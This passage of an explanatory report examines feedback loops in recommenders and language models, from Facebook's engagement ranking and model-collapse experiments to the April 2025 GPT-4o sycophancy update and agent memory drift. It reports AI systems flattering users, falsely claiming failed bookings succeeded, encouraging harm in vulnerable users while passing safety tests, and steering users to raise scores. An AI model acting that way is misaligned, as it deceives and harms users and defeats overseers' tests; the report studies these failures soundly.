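Because the simulation keeps tastes fixed, it can show a change in behaviour but not in preferences. Chaney and colleagues also point out that testing on old logs favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. For example, researchers often test new methods on data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour, so methods that work the same way will probably score well.

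### Interests that grow with each click

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a recommender that changes what users like. A number μ represents a user's interest in an item, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Each time the system displays the item, μ rises by a small amount δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if they don't.

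If δ = 0.01 and a user's interest in an item is 1, the user clicks on it 73% of the time, and interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per display. Ignoring random variation, interest reaches 2 after about 160 displays, and the user then clicks 88% of the time. Interest rises faster as it grows. Interest that starts at −1 falls in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item forever. When a user's interests behave like this, the recommender affects only how quickly they degenerate.

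In the simulation, interests degenerated slowest under random recommendations and next slowest under two standard methods that deliberately try out uncertain items. They degenerated faster under a recommender that had exact data on the user's current interests, and fastest under one that chose the items with the largest δ. Clicking on some items reduced interest (δ was negative), but every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its choices to the five most strongly self-reinforcing items.

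Improving a model's accuracy can make the problem worse. Showing random items can also backfire, because it helps the system find the items that reinforce themselves most. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item.

Hardt's more reassuring watch-time result doesn't apply to this simulation, because it requires a stable signal and the simulated users' interests change in response to what the system shows them. Which model is closer to reality depends on how people react to repetition. Someone who has watched forty videos about sourdough may want another or may be tired of the subject, and Jiang and colleagues had no data on how common each reaction is.

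### Scoring better by changing the users

A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score better by influencing its users, for example by driving away those with unusual tastes so that the rest are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argue that designers normally want the system only to predict its users better, but the accuracy score also rewards influencing them. The same problem can arise with any system that learns from human feedback, including chatbots trained on user approval.

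Whether a system steers its users depends partly on how it learns. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. A recommender that learns only from its error on the current click gets no credit for how today's recommendation affects next month's users, so the incentive to change them is present but hidden.

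Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out when such an incentive stops being hidden. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If the other number has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 in the next round. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting zero.

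The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers want the learner to consider only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it resembles a recommender giving up a click today to get easier users tomorrow.

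The basic learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now failed, particularly in large populations, although the error or reward formula had not changed. A learner that happens to cooperate is still benefiting from its earlier cooperation when the program compares scores, so it does well and gets copied.

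Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without a population, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where displaying an article increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made the readership and its interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. The simulation's design guaranteed some change, so the important result is that population-based training increased it.

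They tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its earlier actions. This largely worked in the two small tests but not on the news site.

Companies may create a similar incentive without population-based training. Suppose a platform runs five versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if each version learned only from immediate clicks, the company is selecting for effects that take a month to appear, and the winner could be the version that made its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from their argument. An auditor who checked only what each model was trained to predict would miss this incentive.

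### Estimating the change before deployment

Some platforms train recommenders to maximise long-term engagement using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its total reward. This makes the incentive to change users explicit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalise unwanted changes during training.

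Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a formula for how people with given preferences choose between items. A neural network trained on past recommendations and choices learns how preferences tend to change. The designers can then simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender before deploying it.

Anyone tracking these changes also needs to decide which ones are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues score the items that users choose under the new recommender by the preferences those users had at the start, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. If the items score well by a user's new preferences but badly by the other two sets, the recommender may have changed the user's preferences instead of satisfying them.

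They tested this on simulated users who were more predictable, and therefore easier to satisfy, when they had certain tastes. The scores are totals over each user's whole run:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
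| Maximises long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender is clearly the best on the usual measure, shown in the first column. But it achieved this by moving users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy, and the items it recommended had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term system. It greatly raised the other two scores, as expected, because the penalised system was trained partly to maximise them.

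These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used estimates of those preferences instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the harmful one looked better than it was, with its three scores adding up to 8.91 instead of 6.33.

Choosing a baseline is a value judgement. If the baseline were a user's initial preferences, gradually learning to love jazz would count as a problem. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, and in this simulation they moved users in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Krueger and colleagues argue that it is often better to remove the incentive to change people than to reward a system for keeping them the same, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

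Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users, and they acknowledge that this would not happen in every real setting. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative change happens in practice.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would change how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the scrolling page where users spent most of their time. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* that the aim was for people to connect more and consume less media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on the site.

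Mosseri announced that Facebook would pursue this aim by predicting which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and ranking them higher. Axios' *Media Trends* (2018) reported that the company would stop measuring success by time spent and focus on engagement, such as comments. So Facebook replaced one proxy with another that it had some reason to think was better.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents, describes the points system behind the new measure. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with further adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while a post with 20 likes and ten long comments earned 320,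 whether the comments were friendly or furious.

The documents also show that Facebook had a business motive, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. The change worked in this respect, since the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. According to one memo, users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant ones.

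But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

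This feedback loop works through the people who write the posts. Facebook's ranking rewarded comments, so publishers wrote more of what drew comments, and their posts became part of the data on what people responded to. The publishers were behaving like the loan applicants who open credit lines to raise their scores. The loop could have made the feed angrier even if no reader's preferences had changed.

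As a remedy, Facebook's staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but not to launching it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions). MSI was supposed to measure the platform's health, but by then it had replaced health as the aim, since a change meant to make the platform healthier could be rejected for lowering MSI.

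The evidence about publishers and parties comes largely from their own accounts, and they had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%. But the finding covers the 15 months after violent clashes over Catalan separatism, and those clashes could easily explain the rise.

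Facebook disputed the Journal's coverage. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before social media. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation and that a team at the company worked to limit this. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees.

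The memos claimed that the ranking rewarded anger. Stone's reply is reasonable, but it answers a stronger claim. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Experiments on real feeds

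Early field studies gave mixed results. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), which found that both the films the site recommended and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. They also cite a study of Facebook by Bakshy and colleagues (2015), in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

Randomised experiments can separate these causes better. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil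 content. But their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not change significantly.

A companion experiment by the same team removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for spreading misinformation and anger. Participants saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. They also knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes again did not change significantly.

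An audit of YouTube found a similar result. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that switched to following the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users had chosen for themselves.

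These results count against the idea that ranking quickly changes what people believe, but they don't show that engagement is a good proxy for what users want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed for the same users. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

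Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find a change in attitudes. In 2023 they randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their opinions on some current political issues became more conservative. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or their hostility towards the other side.

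The study suggests a reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts. This could also help explain why the Meta experiment found so little. Its participants had already been using a ranked feed, and three months without it may not have undone the ranking's effect on their lists of friends and pages.

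All of these experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of users and left everyone else's the same. Publishers and parties therefore had no reason to write differently, and participants with a chronological feed still read posts written to rank well in the algorithmic one. This meant the experiments could not detect the shift towards outrage that Facebook's researchers found among publishers and parties. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in a country or language and track what those users began to post.

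## How do language models and agents change through their own output and their users?

Facebook's ranking influenced what publishers wrote, and their posts then became data for the ranking. A language model affects its own data more directly, because it writes the text itself. It is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

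People post some of the text written by language models online, where developers collect it to train new models. Developers also train models on users' ratings of answers. A model can also read its own earlier output while it works, particularly in an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions such as searching files or sending emails. This can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody retrains the model.

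### Rare topics disappear first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Suppose one sentence in a collection of 1,000 is about a rare disease. If a model learns the frequency of every topic perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those sentences would then give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model trained the same way could bring it back. Common topics can vanish too, though this takes longer. Shumailov and colleagues show that eventually only one topic remains, and that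 each topic's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original collection.

With 1,000 sentences per generation, overall variety declines slowly. The chance that two randomly chosen sentences have different topics halves about every 700 generations. But phrases that occur only a few times can vanish in a generation or two, and even a very large collection of real text contains huge numbers of them.

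Sampling causes these losses even if every model learns its data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. These errors can add to the losses from sampling or partly offset them.

To test the idea on text, they took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training data for the next generation. They then tested every generation on real articles by measuring its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

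Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. Some of the generated text became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition didn't help, and it doubled perplexity.

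"Collapse" is a strong word for these numbers. Even the worst runs ended at a perplexity of around 60, well below the model's initial 115, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the models still learned part of the task from generated text. The result on complete collapse concerns infinitely many generations.

### Keeping the first data set

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced all earlier data. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing earlier data and adding new output to it.

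They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the original ones. The table gives model sizes in millions of parameters and the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-back stories.

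| Model | First generation | Fourth generation, data replaced | Fourth generation, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2 (9), low temperature | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 (12) | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 (42) | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 (126) | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Every model got worse when new data replaced the old and slightly better when the data accumulated. After ten generations of replacement, the ordinary GPT-2 model's loss was 2.91, so its perplexity had roughly tripled, from 6 to 18. At a low temperature, which makes a model pick its most probable tokens more often, the loss reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000.

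The accumulating models had more text to learn from, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the data with an equally large set written entirely by the latest model. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation. However, the improvement under accumulation may partly reflect the extra training steps those models went through.

Linear regression shows why old data help. Suppose every generation adds the same number of data points, labelled by the latest model with some random noise. Let *c* be the first model's average error. If new data replace the old, each generation adds its own noise to the noise it inherited, so the error after *n* generations is

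*c* × *n*

If the data accumulate, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted model by 1/*i* as much, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The total is

*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds about 1.64*c*. After 100 generations, the error is 100*c* with replacement and 1.63*c* with accumulation. If the latest model writes all the data but the data set grows just as fast, the error is about 5.2*c* and keeps rising slowly.

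Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their setting pessimistic because nobody adds human text after the first round. The first data set, TinyStories, is not human text either, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that an unchanging first data set keeps later models close to it, whether people or models wrote it. Accumulation will also help preserve any faults in that data set.

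The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. Accumulating the data greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose, and glasses and accessories seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit, while Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare cases as early collapse. The face generator could have collapsed by the second definition without collapsing by the first. The second definition is more useful to a designer who wants a system to work for unusual people as well as typical ones.

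Later work has mostly supported keeping some original data. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that error stays bounded if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that models need a non-negligible share of real data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

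These studies mostly follow one line of models, each learning from its predecessors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* points out that researchers know much less about the long-term effects when different developers' models learn from one another. That situation resembles the web more closely, since a developer who kept its own model's output out of the training data would still collect text generated by other companies' models.

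### Always choosing the likeliest answer

A model can stay accurate overall while a particular bias grows. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. In the training data, two thirds of these photographs are labelled "nurse", so a model that always picks the most likely label will label them all "nurse". If people post photographs with the model's labels, the next training set will contain too many "nurse" labels. But if the model picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned, it will label two thirds of the photographs "nurse", and the proportion in the data will stay the same.

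Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow when people keep supplying some of the labels. Suppose each model overstates the share of nurses in its training data by 2 percentage points, and models supply 80% of the new labels in every round. The data set will eventually contain 8 points too many nurses. At that stage the model's labels are 10 points too high, and since they make up 80% of the new labels, the new data are again 8 points too high. In general, if a model adds an error of δ and each round contains *m* human labels and *k* model labels, the model's total bias never exceeds

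δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

With 80% model labels, the limit is five times δ, and with 50% it is twice δ. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data set gets larger.

The limit is useful only if δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto tested it on photographs of everyday activities, using those in which 60–80% of the people were labelled "female". The average in the data was about 70%, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was already 20 points. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. For activities with a male majority, the predictions shifted towards "male".

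In an easier test, where half the pictures were of dogs, the share of dogs among the predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. The model's overall accuracy improved at the same time because the data set was growing, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the shift.

For text, Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of choosing what a model writes. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation. They ran each method for 13 rounds with GPT-2, which supplied 80% of the new data. They measured repetition by counting quotation marks, because the repetitive passages tended to be full of them. The average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, while with beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit.

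The share of toxic texts, by contrast, stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, although 23% of the original texts were toxic. So choosing the most likely text, as beam search tries to do, exaggerates whatever is already common, in this case politeness.

This may explain some of the damage that Shumailov and colleagues found, because their models generated text with beam search. It also fits the very high losses at a low temperature in the TinyStories experiment. But it can't explain all of the damage, because models that sampled normally also got worse when Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old data.

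All of these are laboratory results, but Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers started watermarking the output of their deployed translation system because they worried that the system would train on its own translations from the web.

### How much new human text is enough?

Hardt found that retraining can recover a signal the model doesn't influence, and applies the same idea to language models, with human text as the stable signal. In each round, a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. With unlimited data, the new model matches this mixture exactly, so each round multiplies the model's distance from human text by λ. Even if 90% of the data is generated, the distance halves in about seven rounds.

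The model still converges to human text if the human share shrinks over time, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast. A share of 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on is enough, because the sum of these fractions grows without limit. If the share is instead 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the model's distance from human text never falls below half of its starting value.

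Keeping all the old generated text makes convergence much slower, because it also preserves the mistakes that earlier models added to the pool. After *t* rounds, the distance is roughly proportional to *t*^(−*r*), where *r* is the human share of each round's new data. If *r* is 10%, halving the distance requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand. The TinyStories experiment doesn't show this drawback of accumulation.

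Hardt and Shumailov reach different conclusions about what happens without human text. In Hardt's model, each language model copies its predecessor exactly, so nothing changes, whereas in Shumailov's, topics disappear until only one is left. The results differ because Hardt assumes unlimited data, which means nothing can drop out by chance. His result therefore offers little reassurance that later models will retain information about rare diseases or unusual dialects.

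If people pick up phrases from chatbots, the models will partly shape even the stable signal. Developers may also overestimate the human share of their data. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track generated content at scale, and suggest that companies that collected web text before language models became popular may have a lasting advantage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

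The best-documented case of unintended change in a deployed language model involves user approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reported that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

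OpenAI says that to produce such updates, it takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model answers prompts, and training makes answers that score well on several reward signals more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

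The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of this, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 10% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

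Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

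The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the update was likely to do well in the test whether or not its answers had improved. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its feed by the engagement measure that the feed was built to increase.

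By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin". He welcomed the second account and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

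In the second account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had included too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

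This is strong evidence that an update can move a deployed system away from its maker's written aims, since OpenAI's model specification discourages sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because OpenAI described a single update and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The thumbs signal may have been only a small part of the cause. OpenAI also did not report whether sycophancy had built up over the several earlier updates since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024.

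### Training on simulated thumbs

Some months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer relies on such ratings round after round. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved answers more likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

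There were four settings, and in each one the simulated users sometimes rewarded bad answers:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Supporting the wish | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
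| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model nearly always behaved well, except in some conversations about trying something harmful. Bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The training method produced varied answers at random and reinforced those that users approved of. This was enough to cause the bad behaviour, even though the method had no way to plan a deception.

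It is unrealistic to assume, as in the first setting, that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population. A short description of each user suggested that the person was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made independent decisions. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful answers. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

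This kind of sycophancy would be much harder to notice than GPT-4o's, which affected answers to users in general. If the model gave harmful answers to 2% of users, someone who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Average ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the harmed users give those answers a thumbs-up.

Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy tests is sensible, but a model that flatters only the most easily influenced people could still pass such tests.

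Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

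They also let the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it presented the harmful answer as good for the user. A developer checking it for bad intentions could easily conclude that there were none.

Williams and colleagues obtained these results in laboratory settings they chose because they expected problems there. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in general, and that the setting in which users try something harmful and enjoy it is unrealistic. User approval was also the only reward in the basic experiments, whereas OpenAI combined it with several other signals. The experiments therefore show what rewarding user approval can produce when little opposes it, but not how many users of a commercial chatbot reward harmful answers. The 2% result means that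 a small share of such users could be enough to cause problems.

### Drift without retraining

The weights of a language model, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. But its answers also depend on the context, the text it receives with each request. In a long conversation, the context includes the model's own earlier replies. If the second reply contains a wrong assumption, later replies may build on it, and by the tenth the context may include several pages based on that assumption.

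The simplest loop of this kind feeds each output back in as the next input. For example, an office might use a model to reword a notice, then to reword the new version. *Markovian Generation Chains* studies such loops with the same model, instructions and settings at every step. Each version depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The paper distinguishes this from model collapse because no training takes place. It also notes that sentence variety can increase, so the tendency towards sameness in the retraining experiments may not carry over to these loops.

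A conversation normally stops influencing an agent when it ends, but memory lets that influence continue. Many agents save notes, past cases or facts about a user, and later look up the entries that seem relevant and add them to the context. The agent's earlier output then affects its behavior much as training data would, without any further training.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide borderline refund claims and wants it to approve about half. The shop gives the agent ten saved cases that ended in a refund and ten that ended in a refusal. For each new claim, the agent picks a saved case at random and makes the same decision. If the customer rates the conversation well, the agent adds the new case to its saved cases. Say 90% of customers give a good rating after a refund and 30% after a refusal.

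Ignoring chance variation, after about 110 claims the agent will have 80 saved refunds and 20 saved refusals, and it will grant four claims in five. If this continues, it will eventually grant nearly all of them, even though the model and its instructions have not changed. This is the same urn model as for police patrols, with good ratings in place of discovered crimes. If the agent saved every case regardless of rating, the share of refunds would still drift randomly, but it would typically end up within about eleven percentage points of one half.

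The example is deliberately crude. A real agent would look for similar cases instead of random ones, and written rules would limit what it could do. But the example shows that a shop's seemingly reasonable decision to learn from conversations that went well can create a strong feedback loop.

In its second account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that it had seen user memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It gave no figures. Its promise to announce updates wouldn't help much here, because the stored memory about a user can grow and change the model's answers between updates.

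### Agents that write their own tools

Some agents also write small programs, save them and use them again. This saves time, but a program that was safe for one task may be unsafe for another. For example, an agent asked to share a brochure with a customer might write a program that uploads a file and creates a public link, and save it as "share file". If someone else asks the agent months later to share the payroll with an accountant, it might find and run the same program, which would work as written and put everyone's salary on a public web page.

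In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) study agents that improve themselves through experience. They call it "misevolution" when this leads to unintended or harmful results. Agents' safety alignment (their tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous actions) could degrade as they accumulated memories. Agents also introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Misevolution occurred even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

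Shao and colleagues call misevolution a widespread risk and describe their work as the first systematic study of it. Their evidence comes from experiments on several kinds of agent and model. The experiments don't measure how often misevolution happens in commercial products, which would depend on what each product saves, who can edit it and how long it is kept. A chatbot that remembers a user's name and favourite recipes has far fewer ways to go wrong than an agent that rewrites its own programs.

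Retraining gives a developer a natural point at which to test the new model before release, even if the tests miss something, as they did in April 2025. An agent that learns through its memory and tools changes during use, with no natural point for testing. If its operator repeats the original approval tests on a fresh copy with an empty memory, the copy will pass as before, because the tests leave out the files that hold everything the agent has learned since.

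## How can an operator detect a feedback loop and weaken it?

Approval tests can miss drift that develops during use, so operators also monitor live systems. Ordinary monitoring can show that something has changed by comparing recent data with a reference, such as the model's training data. To find out whether the system caused the change, an operator usually has to vary some of its predictions on purpose.

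### Comparing live data with a reference

In credit scoring, the most widely used measure of this kind is the population stability index (PSI), according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). To calculate it, a bank sorts applicants into bins, for instance by income. If *qⱼ* is bin *j*'s share of the reference data and *pⱼ* is its share of recent applicants, then

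PSI = Σ (*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*) ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

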